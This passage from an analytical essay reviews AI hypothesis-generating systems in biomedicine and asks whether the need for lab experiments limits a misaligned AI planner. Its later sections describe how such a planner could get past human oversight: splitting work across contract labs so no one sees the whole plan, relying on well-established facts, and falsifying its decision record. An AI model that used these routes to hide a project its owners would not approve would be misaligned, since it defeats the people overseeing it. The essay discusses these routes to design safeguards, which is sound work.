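Gottweis and colleagues name the drugs that failed, which is good practice, but a figure caption in the same paper states that experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses. Someone who read only the caption would be misled. The team also acknowledges that Co-Scientist may pass on irreproducible findings from its sources and lacks access to negative results.

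The liver scarring study is unusual because it compared the AI system's choices with a scientist's. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein that control gene activity, and two of these approaches reduced scarring in the organoids without toxic effects. The drug for the third did not work and was toxic. Neither of the two targets the scientist chose from the literature worked. This is encouraging for the AI system, but the comparison can't show that it chose better than the scientist, because if two of five targets work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

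Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read hundreds of papers and suggested helping cells in the retina clear away debris (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). It ranked 30 candidate treatments, and the researchers tested the top five. One, Y-27632, increased the clearing of debris, but a paper Robin had found already reported this effect. The researchers then tested ten drugs from a second round, and the glaucoma drug ripasudil did best.

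Robin's analysis put ripasudil's effect at 7.5 times the normal level, while a human analysis of the same data put it at 1.75 times. The result of a new experiment is therefore only as reliable as the analysis of its data, and an automated planner may have nobody to check that analysis. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), an announcement of the journal version, reports further tests in primary human retinal cells and a second compound, KL001, that acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

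In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest drug combinations for breast cancer. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, three of the first 12 combinations did better than known effective ones, and three of four in a second round showed some synergy. Showing some synergy sounds easier than beating known effective combinations, so the rise from 25% to 75% may not mean that GPT-4 had learned from the first round. *Hakken* (2026) describes a program that predicts future biomedical discoveries. Experts chose three of its predictions for how interesting and relevant they seemed, an outside contract laboratory tested them, and the paper reports that two were confirmed.

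| System and task | Proposals tested | Held | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 of the top 30 | 3 | Oncologists |
| Co-Scientist, drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia | 3 | 1 | Experts |
| Co-Scientist, targets for liver scarring | 3 | 2 | Experts |
| Robin, drugs for an eye disease | 5 of 30, then 10 | One highlighted in each round | Researchers, following Robin's ranking in the first round |
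| Hakken, links between genes | 3 | 2 | Experts |

In the three Co-Scientist rows, six of 11 proposals (55%) held up. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. People also selected the proposals, so their judgment may explain part of the success. More importantly, nobody tested a random selection of similar drugs alongside the proposed ones. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some concentration, so without that comparison it's hard to tell how much the system's reading contributed.

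*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the important question about such systems is which level of claim an experiment supports. Binimetinib passed the test in cells, but had already done poorly on its own in a trial with patients. Most of these experiments tested something like the second claim in the knee plan, that a compound acts on its target, and none tested whether patients feel better. A few AI-assisted projects have gone further. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists one that combined text mining with other data to choose the protein TNIK as a drug target and reached phase II trials.

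Kosmos doesn't belong in the table because its creators checked its findings with existing data and expert review, not with new laboratory experiments. Scientists judged 102 statements from three of its reports and found that 86% of those based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82% of those based on the literature, but only 58% of those that interpreted the two together. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. This weakness in interpretation would hurt a planner, which has to combine findings from different sources to decide what to do.

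### The argument that experiments keep a planner in check

If a planner needs experiments, it can't act faster than laboratories can supply results. It also depends on laboratory staff, any of whom can ask what an experiment is for and refuse to do it. On this view, the unreliability of the literature is a safeguard of sorts, because a planner that works only from papers will usually fail, and one that tests their claims will attract attention.

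*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) provides the best support for the first part of the argument. It contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program can check huge numbers of candidate answers at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Zitnik proposes research in which AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results come in, but scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Titotal's reply to Yudkowsky also supports the argument, since it holds that even a far more intelligent system would need suitable experiments.

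The teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both emphasise that "a scientist would always be in the loop", according to Nature Asia. At present this is partly a necessity. People ran Robin's experiments and replaced one of the materials it had specified with one that was easier to get.

The more tests a plan needs, the more likely someone is to notice something wrong. Suppose a planner is pursuing a project that its owners would not approve, and the person handling each test has an independent 10% chance of realising this. The chance that at least one person notices is 72% over 12 tests and 19% over two. This safeguard is therefore much stronger against plans that need a lot of new biology.

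### The argument that a planner can get around the limit

A planner can prefer facts that many laboratories have confirmed by different methods, such as that insulin lowers blood sugar. Suppose four of the five claims in a plan are well established and each have a 97% chance of being true, while the fifth has a 50% chance. If the planner has alternatives for the doubtful claim, it needs two or three tests on average to bring the chance that the whole plan is sound to 83%. The average failure rate of published findings is the wrong number to use for such a plan, because only one of its claims is the kind that often fails.

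Some goals need no new biology. Companies have used modified microbes to make insulin for decades, so making more of it would not require a planner to rely on a fragile claim from a recent paper. Finding a new treatment for worn cartilage is different, because the best-established facts about cartilage have been available for years, and if they were enough to produce one, somebody would probably have used them already.

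Knowing well-established facts isn't enough to carry out a procedure. Published methods often leave out details a planner would need, as the cancer project found. A planner might know that microbes can make insulin and still need many attempts before its own cultures produced any. This supports the view that experiments will slow a planner down, although companies that already have the skill may sell it the product or service.

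A planner can also pay others to run its tests, as *Hakken* did with a contract laboratory. People are still involved, but they may see only one experiment and not the plan behind it. In the calculation above, each person's chance of noticing would then be well below 10%, and the chances would no longer be independent, because everyone would lack the same information.

Automation is the strongest reason to think the limit will weaken. King argues that AI scientists will make research faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and that thousands of them could eventually work on a single problem. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already connects language models to automated equipment for growing and analysing yeast. The system found, for example, that the amino acid glutamate slows the growth of yeast treated with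 the compound spermine. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), a news article from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes yeast research there that used an updated version of the robot Eve and involved minimal human intervention.

Automation speeds up some parts of an experiment much more than others. Suppose it takes 26 weeks to test compound C in mice, including eight weeks of treatment. If robots and software did everything else ten times faster, the test would still take almost ten weeks. Even if everything else took no time, the test would be only about three times faster, because the cartilage needs eight weeks to respond. A planner could work through alternatives faster by running many such tests in parallel, but each round would still take at least eight weeks. Yeast grows much faster than mouse cartilage changes,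 so results from automated yeast laboratories are weak evidence of how soon tests in animals or patients will speed up.

Automation may weaken human oversight more than it shortens experiments. In the self-driving laboratories that King describes, people set the question, the permitted actions and the limits in advance, and need not approve each experiment. People might then have one chance to object during a run of twelve tests, instead of twelve. King warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. He proposes that each system have a component that controls what it is allowed to do, a record of every important decision, and ways for human scientists to inspect its reasoning and intervene.

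Zitnik's proposal that AI should keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it could serve a similar purpose. Laboratory staff who could see that record before accepting an order would know what an experiment was for. A planner could falsify the record to hide its purpose, so people would need a way to check it.
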